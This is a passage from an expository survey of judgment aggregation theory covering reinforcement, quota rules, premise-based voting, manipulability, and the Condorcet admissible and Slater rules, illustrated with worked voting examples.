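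- Divide them into {1, 1, 2} and {3, 3, 2}. The outcomes are the judgment sets of experts 1 and 3, which both contain "if p then q".
- Divide them into {2, 2, 1} and {3, 3, 1}. The outcomes are the judgment sets of experts 2 and 3, which both contain not-q.

The six experts together would have to accept p, "if p then q" and not-q, which is inconsistent. Ann, Bob and Chloé's rankings have the same pattern of answers, so by the same argument Smith's condition is also incompatible with following a majority that agrees on a whole ranking.

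A similar conflict arises when a rule elects winners instead of returning rankings, because a winner is also only part of a ranking. No voting rule can satisfy reinforcement for winners and always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Brandt and colleagues looked for the smallest electorates in which the conflict appears with exactly three candidates. If the rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, five voters are enough. Their proof uses three small profiles, where "abc" is a ballot that ranks a first, b second and c third:

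- P₁ has one voter, with the ballot cab.
- P₂ has two voters, with the ballots abc and bac.
- P₃ has three voters, with the ballots abc, bca and cab.

In P₁, the only winner is c. If c also won in P₂, reinforcement would make c a winner in P₁ + P₂. But a beats both b and c there by two votes to one, so a must be the only winner. Hence c does not win in P₂. Since a and b have symmetrical positions in P₂, both win. In P₃, all three candidates have symmetrical positions, so all of them win. Reinforcement therefore requires the winners in P₂ + P₃ to be a and b. But a beats both b and c by three to two among those five voters, so a must be the only winner.

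The five-voter profile also shows why point systems cannot always elect the Condorcet winner. Two voters rank a first, two rank it second and one ranks it last, and the same is true of b. Every point system therefore gives a and b equal totals, although a majority prefers a to b.

If the rule may treat voters or candidates unequally, the conflict appears with eight voters. Brandt and colleagues found this with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and they have no human-readable proof. With nine voters there is a short proof. Suppose six voters form two copies of the cycle abc, bca, cab. At least one candidate wins, and we can call that candidate a. Three more voters then join with the ballots acb, acb and cab, and a is the Condorcet winner among these three. In the merged group, subset-reinforcement requires a to win and superset-reinforcement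 allows no other winner, but c now beats both a and b by five votes to four, so either half of reinforcement is enough for a conflict.

These numbers are the lowest possible. Black's rule is one of several rules that treat voters and candidates equally and satisfy both requirements for up to four voters. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the candidate with the highest Borda score. Brandt and colleagues constructed a rule that does not treat candidates equally but satisfies both requirements for up to seven voters. It breaks ties with a table of points that changes with the size of the electorate, so it is not homogeneous. In one eight-voter profile it elects c, but doubling that profile makes a the only winner.

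One response is to give up reinforcement for winners. However, Brandt and colleagues point out that the nine-voter proof uses an especially persuasive case of the axiom. Candidate a is winning but loses when new voters join, even though those voters collectively regard a as the strongest candidate.

The conflict disappears if the outcome is a whole ranking. For example, one rule chooses the ranking that differs from the ballots on the fewest pairs in total. It returns a tie between abc and bac for P₂, and between abc, bca and cab for P₃. Only abc is in both outputs, so reinforcement requires abc for P₂ + P₃, where it is also the majority ranking. Candidate b is at the top of a ranking in each output, but the rankings differ (bac for P₂ and bca for P₃), so reinforcement for rankings does not protect b's shared first place as reinforcement for winners would.

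This is the median rule applied to rankings. It satisfies reinforcement by the proof above, and it follows the majority whenever the majority verdicts are consistent. H. P. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that, for rankings, no other rule that treats all candidates alike does both. The same reasoning about sums applies to complete judgment sets on any agenda, so a rule can satisfy both reinforcement and majority preservation there too. But if a group uses such a rule and announces only the winner, or only the verdict on one proposition, reinforcement is no longer guaranteed for what it announces.

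### Compromise or evidence

Nehring and Pivato argue that the case for reinforcement depends on what the group's judgment is for. They distinguish a *compromise*, which accommodates the members' own views as well as possible, from a *consensus*, the conclusion an impartial observer would draw from the members' judgments. A compromise suits people deciding for themselves, like Nehring's two business partners. Committees such as courts and central banks often exist to make decisions that are sound from an outsider's point of view, which fits consensus.

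Reinforcement is most convincing when the group seeks a compromise. A voter's burden is the number of issues on which the group's judgment set differs from the voter's own. If J minimizes the total burden in the north and in the south, it also minimizes the total across both. The proof is the earlier one about sums, with distances interpreted as burdens. The argument assumes that a good compromise has a low total burden. A group that cared most about its worst-off member, and so minimized the largest burden on any one voter, would have no reason to accept the argument.

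Nehring and Pivato find reinforcement less compelling when votes are treated as evidence. Suppose the northern voters are unanimous on some issue, the southern voters are almost evenly split on it, and the rule selects the same judgment set J for both. If the groups are equally large, the merged group has a clear majority on the issue but is far from unanimous. This evidence differs from either group's, and an observer might reasonably think it supports some other set K.

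Nehring and Pivato describe a class of rules that behave in this way. An *additive majority rule* gives each issue a weight based on its majority margin, measured as a share of the electorate. It then adds up the weights of the majorities that each judgment set agrees with, and returns the sets with the highest total. The weight may grow faster than the margin, so that near-unanimity counts for much more than a narrow lead. On the disputed issue, the margin is 1 in the north and close to 0 in the south. If the weight is the cube of the margin, the two weights are 1 and about 0, and their average is about 1/2. In the merged group the margin is about 1/2, so the weight is only about 1/8, and other issues may now outweigh this one. This cannot happen if the weight is proportional to the margin, because the merged weight is then always the average of the two.

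The strength of the objection depends on how the voters' errors are related. Suppose the voters judge independently, given the truth. Then the probability of the profile, if J is the truth, is a product with one factor for each voter, and its logarithm is a sum with one term for each voter. A rule that returns the set under which the observed votes were most probable therefore adds up scores, so it satisfies reinforcement. In this case, the southern split does not weaken northern unanimity as evidence.

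This changes if the voters share a source of error. If no one knows how hard a question is, disagreement in the south is a sign that it is hard, and an observer should then trust the northern voters less. Unequal initial odds can also justify violating reinforcement. In the earlier example, where p starts at 1 to 10, a panel's vote of 4 to 2 for p raises the odds only to 4 to 10, so an observer who saw either of two such panels alone would reject p. Their merged vote of 8 to 4 raises the odds to 16 to 10, and the observer should accept p.

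Nehring and Pivato still think there is a good case for reinforcement when votes are evidence, and they base it on another axiom, *Judgement Consistency*, which concerns a change of opinion in one part of a fixed electorate. Suppose some northern voters change their minds while the southern voters' views stay the same. Before the change, K is among the outcomes; afterwards, J is among them and K is not. Now suppose the southern voters had held other views, under which J was among the outcomes even before the northern change. Judgement Consistency requires that the same northern change again leave K out of the outcomes.

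Every rule that adds up scores satisfies this axiom. In the original case, the northern change raises the difference between J's total score and K's from zero or less to more than zero, so it adds a positive amount. It adds the same amount whatever the southern voters think. If J's total minus K's was at least zero before the change, it is positive afterward, and K cannot have the highest total.

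Nehring and Pivato prove that Judgement Consistency and continuity together imply reinforcement. Judgement Consistency therefore looks like the stronger axiom, but they point out that it also makes sense for a group whose membership never changes. A court of nine judges can ask how it should respond when some of its members change their minds, without considering how it would decide if it merged with another court.

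They describe Judgement Consistency as a kind of default principle that a given change of opinion should have the same effect whatever everyone else thinks. Because the axiom leads back to reinforcement, it does not refute the objection about unanimity. Anyone who accepts both that objection and continuity has to reject the axiom. They could argue, for example, that an observer learns more when the last dissenter on a panel gives in than when one member of an evenly divided panel changes sides. That is reasonable if unanimity is a sign that the question was easy. But if the voters' errors are independent, the two changes are equally strong evidence.

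## Voting issue by issue and voting on premises

### Quota rules

The simplest way to combine judgments is to vote on each proposition separately. A *quota rule* gives every proposition a threshold, and the group accepts a proposition exactly when its support reaches that threshold. Thresholds may differ, so a constitutional amendment can need more votes than an ordinary law. Majority voting is the quota rule in which every proposition needs the support of more than half of the voters. Unlike the aggregation rules defined earlier, a quota rule can produce incomplete or inconsistent judgments.

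Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, proved that quota rules are the only rules that accept every profile, treat all voters alike, satisfy independence and monotonicity, and never fix the verdict on a proposition in advance. Under independence and equal treatment, the verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many voters support it. Under monotonicity, if a given number of supporters is enough for acceptance, any larger number is also enough, so there must be a threshold. The theorem uses the demanding version of monotonicity, in which the new supporter of p may change other judgments too. This makes no difference here, because under independence those other judgments cannot affect the verdict on p.

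Dietrich and List keep the number of voters fixed, so for 30 voters a threshold of 20 is the same as a threshold of two thirds. List writes supermajority thresholds as shares of the electorate, and when the electorate can grow, the choice matters. Take thresholds that are shares, and suppose the output is a feasible judgment set. For example, a group voting on one issue might accept p if at least two thirds of the voters do, and otherwise accept not-p. Such a rule satisfies all four axioms:

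- Strong unanimity holds because a share of 100% reaches any threshold.
- Monotonicity holds because an improvement for p raises the share of voters who accept p.
- Homogeneity holds because copying the electorate leaves every share unchanged.
- Reinforcement holds because the share in a merged group lies between the shares in the two original groups. If both groups return the same set, every proposition in it reaches its threshold in the merged group as well.

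The argument for reinforcement applies to each proposition separately, so quota rules based on shares satisfy the stronger condition that a merged group accepts every proposition that both groups accept. This condition led to a contradiction for the six climate experts, and majority voting on each issue produces the same one.

Absolute thresholds satisfy monotonicity but violate homogeneity, reinforcement and unanimity. Suppose p needs ten supporters. A group of nine voters with six supporters rejects p, but two such groups combined have twelve supporters and accept it, which violates both homogeneity and reinforcement. A group of nine voters rejects p even if all of them accept it, which violates unanimity. A threshold of one supporter is an exception, because "at least one voter" means the same as "a share above zero".

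High thresholds also leave issues undecided. Suppose that p and not-p each need two thirds of the votes, and that a group returns both options when neither reaches that threshold. A group that votes 3 to 2 for p returns both, and a group that votes 2 to 1 for p returns only p. Reinforcement requires the merged group to return only p, but 5 votes out of 8 are less than two thirds, so it returns both. The violation disappears if "undecided" counts as a separate outcome, because the two groups then have no outcome in common. Simple majority voting avoids the problem under either reading, because a proposition with a majority in one group and at least a tie in the other has a majority in the merged group.

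### When the output is consistent

Dietrich and List give an exact test for consistency. Let Z be a minimal inconsistent set with |Z| members. A group of n voters can never accept all of Z if and only if the thresholds of the members of Z add up to more than n(|Z| − 1). Each voter accepts at most |Z| − 1 members of Z, so n voters supply at most n(|Z| − 1) acceptances, which is too few to meet thresholds with a higher total. If the thresholds add up to n(|Z| − 1) or less, we can assign each voter one member of Z to reject so that every member still meets its threshold, and the group then accepts all of Z.

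If every proposition has the same threshold, that threshold must exceed 1 − 1/z of the votes, where z is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. For the climate experts' agenda, z is 3, so the threshold must be more than two thirds. In an example from Endriss with 30 judges and z equal to 3, the lowest threshold that guarantees consistency is 21. With a threshold of 20, ten copies of the climate experts' profile would lead to an inconsistent outcome, because p, "if p then q" and not-q would each have 20 supporters and all be accepted. For rankings, z is the number of candidates, because the longest cycle passes through all of them. With ten candidates, each comparison would need more than 90% of the votes.

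Besides leaving issues open, a group using such a rule can fail to accept an obvious consequence of the propositions it accepts. Suppose 20 of 30 experts accept p, "if p then q" and q, five accept only p, and five accept only the conditional. With a threshold of 21, the group accepts p and "if p then q", which have 25 supporters each, but not q, which has 20.

Majority voting is consistent for every size of group only if no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members. For two voters it is always consistent, and for four voters it is consistent if no such set has more than three members. Adding an issue can make an agenda unsafe for majority voting. A court can safely vote on "there was a contract" and "there was a contract and a breach", because the only possible conflict is between rejecting the first and accepting the second. Adding "there was a breach" creates a minimal inconsistent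 set with three members. On safe agendas, every majority-preserving rule agrees with majority voting, so all these rules satisfy the four axioms.

On other agendas, setting different thresholds for different propositions sometimes helps. For p, "if p then q" and q, Dietrich and List show that exactly one quota rule always gives a complete and consistent output. It accepts p only if all voters do, and it accepts q or the conditional if at least one voter does. For the three climate experts, the result is "no, yes, yes", the only feasible set that none of them holds. Dietrich and List call this rule questionable. It still satisfies all four axioms, because "all voters" and "at least one voter" can both be stated as shares of the voters, so the axioms do not guarantee a reasonable rule.

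If "p if and only if q" replaces the conditional, no thresholds guarantee a complete and consistent output. The thresholds of a proposition and its negation must add up to n + 1, so that the group always accepts exactly one of them. The biconditional also forms a minimal inconsistent set with p and not-q, and another with not-p and q. To prevent the group from accepting all three members of either set, the thresholds in each must total more than 2n. If m is the threshold of the biconditional, adding the two inequalities gives 2(n + 1) + 2m > 4n, so m must be n. By the same reasoning, the negation of the biconditional also requires unanimous support. A group that disagrees about the biconditional therefore accepts neither it nor its negation, which leaves the output incomplete.

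Thresholds can look more natural when the logical connections are looser. In an example from Nehring and Puppe, referees judge whether a paper is correct, whether it is original, and whether a journal should publish it. An incorrect paper must be rejected and a correct, original one must be published, but a correct, unoriginal paper may be published or rejected. The journal can use majority voting on correctness and publication if it calls a paper original only when every referee does. Any referee who wants to publish the paper thinks it is correct, so a majority for publication guarantees a majority for correctness. If all the referees find the paper original, those who think it is correct are exactly those who want to publish it, so the two majority votes agree.

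The right thresholds thus depend on the agenda, so Lang and colleagues left quota rules out of their comparison, which covers rules that work on every agenda. They also left out premise-based rules, since these need someone to sort the issues into premises and conclusions.

### The premise-based rule

A group can also restore consistency by voting on issues in order and letting earlier verdicts settle later ones. Dietrich and List illustrate a danger of this method with a government that must judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether action is right if and only if it has such weapons. Majorities reject the first proposition and accept the other two. If the government votes first on the weapons and the biconditional, it concludes that it should not act. If it votes first on the action and the biconditional, it concludes that the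 country has the weapons, which means it derives a factual judgment from its own decision to act.

The *premise-based rule* puts premises before conclusions. The group takes a majority vote on each premise and accepts the conclusions that follow. According to Endriss, the output is complete and consistent for an odd number of voters if the premises are the atomic propositions on the agenda and the agenda includes every atomic proposition that occurs in a conclusion. Every combination of answers on the premises is then consistent, and each settles all the conclusions. The court cases have the same structure, with the law as a constraint.

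With an odd number of voters, this rule is homogeneous. Making k copies of the electorate multiplies each premise's margin by k, and an odd electorate never has a margin of zero, so each premise keeps the same winning side. The rule also satisfies reinforcement for two odd groups. Each group returns a single set, so they share an outcome only if their majorities agree on every premise. Their margins on each premise then have the same sign, so adding them cannot produce a tie or reverse the result.

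Under voting on premises, two panels can accept the same conclusion and still reject it when merged. Suppose the premises are "the road will be cut" and "the railway will be cut", and the conclusion is that at least one of them will be. In a northern panel of three, two engineers expect only the road to be cut and the third expects neither. In a southern panel of three, two expect only the railway to be cut and the third expects neither. Both panels accept the conclusion. In the merged panel, each premise has two supporters out of six, so the panel rejects both premises and therefore the conclusion, even though four of the six engineers accept it. This does not violate reinforcement, because the two panels accepted different premises.

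Monotonicity is a weak requirement for this rule, because no improvements are possible for conclusions. An improvement for a premise adds a supporter and leaves the votes on the other premises unchanged, so the group keeps any premise it had accepted.

Voting on premises fails the demanding version of monotonicity. Suppose three voters judge the premises p and q, and the conclusion is "p if and only if q". The first voter accepts both premises, the second accepts only q, and the third accepts only p. Both premises win a majority, so the group accepts the biconditional, though only the first voter supports it. If the third voter now rejects p as well as q, that voter also supports the biconditional. But p loses its majority while q keeps its own, so the group rejects the biconditional.

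The rule respects unanimous judgments on premises but not on conclusions. In the court case with three premises, it awards damages that every judge would deny, so it violates even weak unanimity. This cannot happen with two premises and an odd number of voters, because the majorities on the two premises share at least one voter, who agrees with the group on both premises and therefore on every conclusion. With three premises, the three majorities may have no voter in common.

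### Monotonicity and strategic voting

So far the voters have reported their judgments truthfully. Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a voter can sometimes, by misreporting, switch the group's verdict on some proposition to the one the voter actually holds. They show that a rule that accepts every profile is not manipulable if and only if it satisfies independence and the demanding version of monotonicity.

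Under independence, a voter can affect the verdict on p only by how they vote on p. If monotonicity also holds, a supporter of p never helps it by voting against it. Without monotonicity, there is some case in which p passes but would fail with one more vote for it, so a supporter could save p by voting against it. When independence fails, a voter may be able to change the verdict on p by misreporting their judgment on another proposition.

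Endriss gives an example for the premise-based rule, with p, q and r as premises:

| Issue | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Outcome | Outcome if judge 3 claims to accept p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| q | no | no | yes | no | no |
| r | no | no | yes | no | no |
| p or q | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| p or r | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

When everyone votes honestly, Judge 3 disagrees with the outcome on four issues. If this judge falsely accepts p, the number of disagreements falls to three. The false vote adds support for p, and the rule responds as monotonicity requires. But it also changes the two conclusions in Judge 3's favor, so monotonicity without independence is not enough to prevent this manipulation.

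Whether judge 3 has a motive to lie depends on what the judge cares about. Endriss assumes that judges want to disagree with the group on as few issues as possible. A judge who cared only about the premises would have no reason to misreport them. It can also be hard to find a lie that helps the judge. Endriss reports that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for this rule, so no known method is fast in every case.

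### Judgments with many possible values

In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extend these results to issues with more than two answers. Suppose three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two:

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
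| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

The group's figures are inconsistent even though each expert's are consistent. The median forecasts of output per worker and the number of workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the average forecasts imply 3,090 billion.

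One of the paper's axioms, *reinforcement monotonicity*, requires the group's answers to stay the same if one person switches to the group's current answers on every issue. The median satisfies this, since moving one estimate to the median does not shift it. Averaging violates it. For example, if five people estimate 10 and five estimate 20, the average is 15, but if one person then moves from 10 to 15, the average rises to 15.5.

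Reinforcement monotonicity is a form of monotonicity and is distinct from reinforcement. It concerns one person changing their mind in a fixed group, whereas reinforcement concerns two groups merging. Neither implies the other. Averaging satisfies reinforcement, because two groups that both average 15 still average 15 when merged. The threshold of ten supporters violates reinforcement but satisfies reinforcement monotonicity, because a voter who adopts the group's verdict only moves the count further in the same direction.

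Theorem 1 applies whenever some set of three or more values is minimally inconsistent, as the three median forecasts are. In that case, no rule with a single output can meet all of these conditions:

- it accepts every profile of consistent judgments and always returns a consistent result;
- it treats all people alike;
- if the group is split between just two sets of answers, the winning side does not depend on which side holds which set;
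- it satisfies independence and reinforcement monotonicity.

Dietrich and List regard independence and reinforcement monotonicity as the most contestable conditions. One reason to accept them is Theorem 2, which shows that a rule that accepts every profile and is free from manipulation must satisfy both. Manipulation means misreporting one's judgment to move the group's value on an issue toward one's own. For example, an expert who thinks an average is too low can raise it by reporting a higher figure than he or she believes. Theorem 3 combines Theorems 1 and 2 to show that where Theorem 1 applies, no rule that meets its other conditions is free from manipulation.

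The conditions in Theorem 2 are necessary but not sufficient, so for an exact characterization Dietrich and List replace reinforcement monotonicity with two requirements. Under *approach monotonicity*, the group's value on an issue does not change when one person's value moves closer to it. Under *non-overshoot*, if someone who agrees with the group's value switches to a different value, the group's value does not move further in that direction than the person's did. The median satisfies independence and both requirements, so it cannot be manipulated, but it does not guarantee consistency.

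Unanimity and monotonicity again split into separate conditions when people may report a range of numbers instead of a single estimate. *Numerical Judgment Aggregation* (Smits 2025) distinguishes agreement on a whole range from two conditions on individual numbers. *Unanimous support* requires the group's range to include any number that lies in everyone's range, and *unanimous refutation* requires it to exclude any number that lies in no one's. Averaging the lower and upper bounds satisfies unanimous support but violates unanimous refutation, since if one person reports only 10 and another only 20, the result is 15, which nobody reported.

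Smits distinguishes two monotonicity conditions. *Monotonic support* requires that an accepted number stay accepted when another person's range changes to include it. *Directionality* requires that the group's bound not fall when one person raises their bound, and not rise when one person lowers it. Averaging satisfies directionality but not monotonic support, for the same reason that it fails reinforcement monotonicity.

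Smits also lists the median as failing monotonic support, but the median satisfies the stated definition. With an odd number of people, a number lies in the median range exactly when a majority report a lower bound at or below it and a majority report an upper bound at or above it. Anyone who changes their range to include the number then counts toward both majorities, so the number stays in the group's range.

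## Rules that look only at which side has the majority

Voting on premises restores consistency by giving some issues priority, so someone has to sort the issues first. Two other rules, which need no sorting, start from the majority set and, if it is inconsistent, discard as little of it as possible. Both ignore the size of each majority.

### The Condorcet admissible and Slater rules

A feasible judgment set is *Condorcet admissible* if no other feasible set contains all the majority verdicts it contains and at least one more. The Condorcet admissible rule returns every such set. The *Slater rule* returns the feasible sets that contain the most majority verdicts. Every Slater output is Condorcet admissible, since no feasible set contains more majority verdicts. When the majority set is consistent, both rules return exactly its feasible completions, so both are majority-preserving.

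The two rules differ on the profile of seventeen voters, where majorities accept "p and r", "p and s", q and t but reject "p and q":

| Way of restoring consistency | Majorities overruled | Condorcet admissible | Slater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "p and q" | one, of 11 voters | yes | yes |
| Reject q | one, of 13 voters | yes | yes |
| Reject "p and r" and "p and s" | two, of 10 voters each | yes | no |

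All the output sets accept t. The Slater rule excludes the last option because that option overrules two majorities. The rule's result therefore depends on how the agenda is written. Every voter gives the same answer to "p and r" as to "p and s". If the group removed "p and s" from the agenda, each option would overrule one majority and the Slater rule would return all three. The admissible rule returns the same three options with or without "p and s".

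Nehring and colleagues trace the Slater rule to a 1961 proposal for rankings, and add that Slater was more interested in measuring how far majority verdicts are from forming a ranking. They base the admissible rule on the idea that one judgment set is more *representative* than another if its verdict has at least as many supporters on every issue and more on some issue. If no issue is tied, this comparison depends only on which side has the majority, not on the exact vote counts. When two sets disagree on an issue, one takes the majority side and the other takes the minority side, so J is more representative than K exactly when J takes the majority side on every issue where they differ. The admissible sets are those for which no feasible set is more representative.

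Nehring and colleagues argue that a group that adopts an inadmissible set cannot claim to follow the majority, because it could have gained majority support on some issue without losing it on any other. They propose that majority rule means choosing an admissible set, and leave open which one. In the comparison by Lang and colleagues, four other rules, including the Slater rule, always choose admissible sets.

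The admissible rule returns at least three judgment sets whenever the majority set is inconsistent, so it often leaves a lot undecided. Let Z be a minimal inconsistent set of majority verdicts. Z has at least three members, because any two majorities share a voter. For each member z, the rest of Z is consistent, so we can add majority verdicts to it until no more can be added consistently. The result is an admissible set that contains all of Z except z, and each choice of z gives a different one.

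With an odd number of voters, the rule leaves an issue open exactly when the majority verdict on it belongs to some minimal inconsistent set of majority verdicts. That is why the seventeen voters settle t. On other agendas, a small conflict can leave every issue open. Nehring and colleagues give an example in which a third of the voters rank four candidates a, b, c, d, another third rank them b, c, d, a, and the rest rank them c, d, a, b. Reversing only the majority verdict on a and b produces the ranking b, c, d, a, the only Slater output. But the admissible rule returns five rankings, namely the three that the voters hold, one in the order d, a, b, c, and one in the order c, a, b, d. Every pair of candidates appears in both orders among the five. In general, a ranking is admissible exactly when each candidate in it beats the next one by a majority. If a majority preferred the lower of two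 neighbors, swapping them would respect one more majority and change nothing else. Conversely, if each candidate beats the next, any ranking that keeps all these verdicts must be the same ranking.

Conflicts between majority verdicts are more limited in budget problems. Suppose three voters divide ten units of money among three projects, and the issues are whether each project should receive at least one unit, at least two units, and so on. The voters propose (5, 4, 1), (6, 1, 3) and (2, 5, 3). The majority verdicts correspond to the median amounts of 5, 4 and 3, which exceed the budget by two units. The group only has to decide where to cut these two units, and the six ways to do so give the admissible allocations, such as (4, 3, 3) and (5, 4, 1). Each cut of one unit overrules one majority, so the Slater rule returns the same six allocations.

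### Majority votes in sequence

Groups often decide issues one at a time. In *sequential majority voting*, the group takes the issues in a fixed order and follows the majority on each one, unless its earlier decisions logically force the opposite answer. For the seventeen voters, the order determines which admissible set results:

- If they vote on "p and r" and q before "p and q", they have to accept "p and q".
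- If they vote on "p and r" and "p and q" before q, they have to reject q.
- If they vote on q and "p and q" before the other two, they have to reject both "p and r" and "p and s".

Nehring and colleagues prove that, when no issue is tied, the admissible sets are exactly the outcomes that some order of votes produces. Suppose a sequence of votes leads to J, and K contains every majority verdict in J and one more. The group must have rejected the extra verdict because it conflicted with majority verdicts already accepted. K contains those verdicts too, so K is inconsistent. Conversely, the group can reach any admissible set by voting first on the issues where that set agrees with the majority. Those verdicts are consistent with each other, so all of them pass. They also determine the remaining decisions, because if another majority verdict were consistent with them, the set would not be admissible.

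The government that voted on weapons and military action in two different orders therefore reached two admissible sets. In a third, it denies that the country has weapons, decides to act anyway, and rejects the principle linking weapons to action.

Nehring and colleagues describe two ways an order can come about. History may determine it, as when a court hears cases in the order they arrive, and the number of admissible sets then indicates how much the outcome depends on accident. Or a chairperson may choose it, in which case the admissible sets are the outcomes the chairperson can choose from while still holding a majority vote at every step. Each admissible set therefore has some claim to be a result of majority rule, but a weak one, since the same votes could have led to a different result.

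### Homogeneity, monotonicity and reinforcement

Copying the electorate leaves the majority side of every issue unchanged. Both rules depend only on the majority set, so both are homogeneous.

Both rules are also monotonic. An improvement for p can only add p to the majority set, remove not-p from it, or do both. Under the Slater rule, a set's score is the number of majority verdicts it keeps. Adding p raises the score of every set that contains p by one, and removing not-p lowers the score of every other set by one, so the rule passes the ordering test.

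Under the admissible rule, J beats K if J contains every majority verdict that K contains and at least one more. If both sets contain p, or neither does, the improvement affects them equally. If J contains p, K does not, and J beats K, then not-p cannot be a majority verdict, because K would contain it and J would not. The improvement then either adds p to the majority set, which helps J, or changes nothing.

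Reinforcement fails for both rules. Suppose a group can accept any two of three proposals a, b and c but cannot afford all three. Six voters are evenly divided among the three pairs, and another voter then joins:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 voters | yes | yes | no |
| 2 voters | yes | no | yes |
| 2 voters | no | yes | yes |
| Support among the six | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The new voter | yes | yes | no |
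| Support among all seven | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Each proposal has a majority among the six voters, so the group must overrule one of the three, and both rules return a three-way tie. For the new voter alone, both rules return only "a and b". This is one of the tied outcomes, so reinforcement requires it to be the only outcome for the merged group. But all three proposals still have majorities among the seven voters, so both rules still return the three-way tie.

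In larger groups, many added votes can leave the result unchanged. If 600 voters were divided in the same way, 199 more voters for a and b could join and the outcome would still be tied, because c would have 400 supporters out of 799, still a majority. One more voter for a and b would split the vote on c evenly, and both rules would then return only "a and b".

Lang and colleagues derive the failure of reinforcement from Young and Levenglick's theorem. On rankings, both rules treat all candidates alike and preserve majorities, so if they satisfied reinforcement they would have to coincide with the median rule, and they do not. The objection is more serious for the Slater rule because that rule is supposed to select an outcome, yet it leaves the seven voters' tie in place even though c has less support than a or b. Someone who uses the admissible sets only to mark the limits of majority rule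 can still break the tie by the size of the majorities, which favors a and b.

### When majorities overrule everyone

The admissible rule satisfies weak unanimity. If every voter accepts p, then p is a consistent majority verdict, and we can add other majority verdicts to it until no more can be added consistently, which gives an admissible set containing p. The same argument works for any majority verdict, so weak unanimity here gives a unanimous judgment no more protection than one that wins by a single vote.

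The rule does not satisfy strong unanimity. The conditional example with one copy of the issues has four admissible sets. Each gives up one of the four conflicting majority verdicts, and one rejects p although all three voters accept it. The Slater rule returns the same four sets. With two or more copies, rejecting p overrules the fewest majorities, so the Slater rule returns only a set that rejects p, which violates even weak unanimity.

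On rankings, however, the Slater rule never overrules a unanimous preference. Suppose every voter ranks c above d, but a ranking puts d above c. Swapping the two candidates makes the ranking agree with the majority on c and d. For any candidate z between them, a majority for d over z implies a majority for c over z, and a majority for z over c implies a majority for z over d, so the swap causes no net loss of agreement with the majority. The new ranking therefore agrees with more majority verdicts than the original, so the original cannot be a Slater output. The admissible rule can overrule a unanimous preference. In the example with four candidates, it returns d, a, b, c, although every voter ranks c above d.

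Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) proved in *Unanimity Overruled* that the admissible rule satisfies strong unanimity exactly when no minimal inconsistent subset of the agenda has four or more members.

Suppose first that no such set has more than three members, that every voter accepts p, and that some admissible set J rejects p. Adding p to the majority verdicts in J must create an inconsistency, since otherwise J would not be admissible. So p belongs to a minimal inconsistent set whose other members are majority verdicts in J. There are at most two of these verdicts, and any two majorities share at least one voter. That voter accepts both verdicts and p, so the voter's judgments are inconsistent, which is impossible.

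Suppose that a minimal inconsistent set Z has at least four members. Choose one of them, p, and three others. Let there be three voters, each of whom rejects a different one of those three and accepts everything else in Z. Each voter is consistent because Z is minimal. All three accept p, and at least two accept each other member of Z. The members of Z other than p are majority verdicts and are consistent with each other, so some admissible set contains them all, and that set has to reject p.

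Lang and colleagues cite this theorem in a footnote but misstate its limit, saying that strong unanimity fails as soon as some minimal inconsistent set has three members. The climate experts' agenda is a counterexample. Its largest minimal inconsistent sets have three members, but any two majorities whose verdicts together ruled out a third verdict would share a voter who rejected it, so it could not have been unanimous. The published version, *Unanimity overruled* (2016), likewise lists rankings of at least four candidates as a case where the problem arises. It does not arise with three candidates, because the longest cycle then has three members.

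The theorem also implies that every rule that chooses from among the admissible sets preserves unanimous judgments. The Slater rule also satisfies strong unanimity on an agenda where every minimal inconsistent set has at most three members.

Many ordinary agendas exceed the limit. Suppose a club must elect exactly two of five candidates, and one member votes for Ana and Eva, one for Ben and Eva, and one for Carl and Eva. Only Eva has a majority, so the club must elect someone else with her, and every choice overrules exactly one majority. Both rules therefore allow the club to elect Eva and the fifth candidate, Dan, for whom nobody voted. The majorities against Ana, Ben and Carl are two to one, while the majority against Dan is unanimous, but neither rule distinguishes between them. With four candidates for two seats, the largest minimal inconsistent sets have three members, so neither rule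 can elect a candidate for whom nobody voted.

### Choosing the order to protect unanimity

Even if some voting orders overrule unanimous judgments, a group might be able to choose one that never does. The order has to work for every profile, because the group chooses it before knowing the votes. Nehring and colleagues show that such orders exist for rankings, with or without ties, and for sorting objects into groups.

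For strict rankings, the group first compares one candidate, x, with all the others. It then compares a second candidate with all those whose position relative to that candidate is still open, and so on. Suppose everyone ranks c above d. Anyone who ranks d above x also ranks c above x, so if d beats x, c does too. The votes on x therefore either put c above x and d below it, or leave both on the same side of x. If no earlier candidate has separated them by the time c or d is compared with the others, the group votes directly on the two and c wins unanimously.

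In the example with four candidates, starting with a gives the ranking c, d, a, b, and starting with b gives a, b, c, d. Both rankings place c above d. This method prevents violations of unanimity, but the chairperson can still affect who wins by choosing the first candidate.

In the court case with three premises, no voting order guarantees that the court respects unanimity. If the court votes on damages last, it can award damages that every judge would deny. Voting on duty last can also fail when all three judges accept duty, one denies only negligence among the premises, another denies only causation, and the third accepts every premise. The first two judges then deny damages and the third awards them. Majorities accept negligence and causation but deny damages, which forces the court to deny duty. A similar profile exists whichever issue comes last, because the minimal inconsistent set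 includes every issue on the agenda.

Larger agendas have the same problem if some minimal inconsistent set has four or more members and voters can give the same answers on all issues outside the set, whichever member they reject. Rankings avoid the problem because the member a voter rejects affects their other answers. In the cycle a, b, c, d, a, a voter who rejects only "d above a" must rank a above c, while a voter who rejects only "b above c" must rank c above a.

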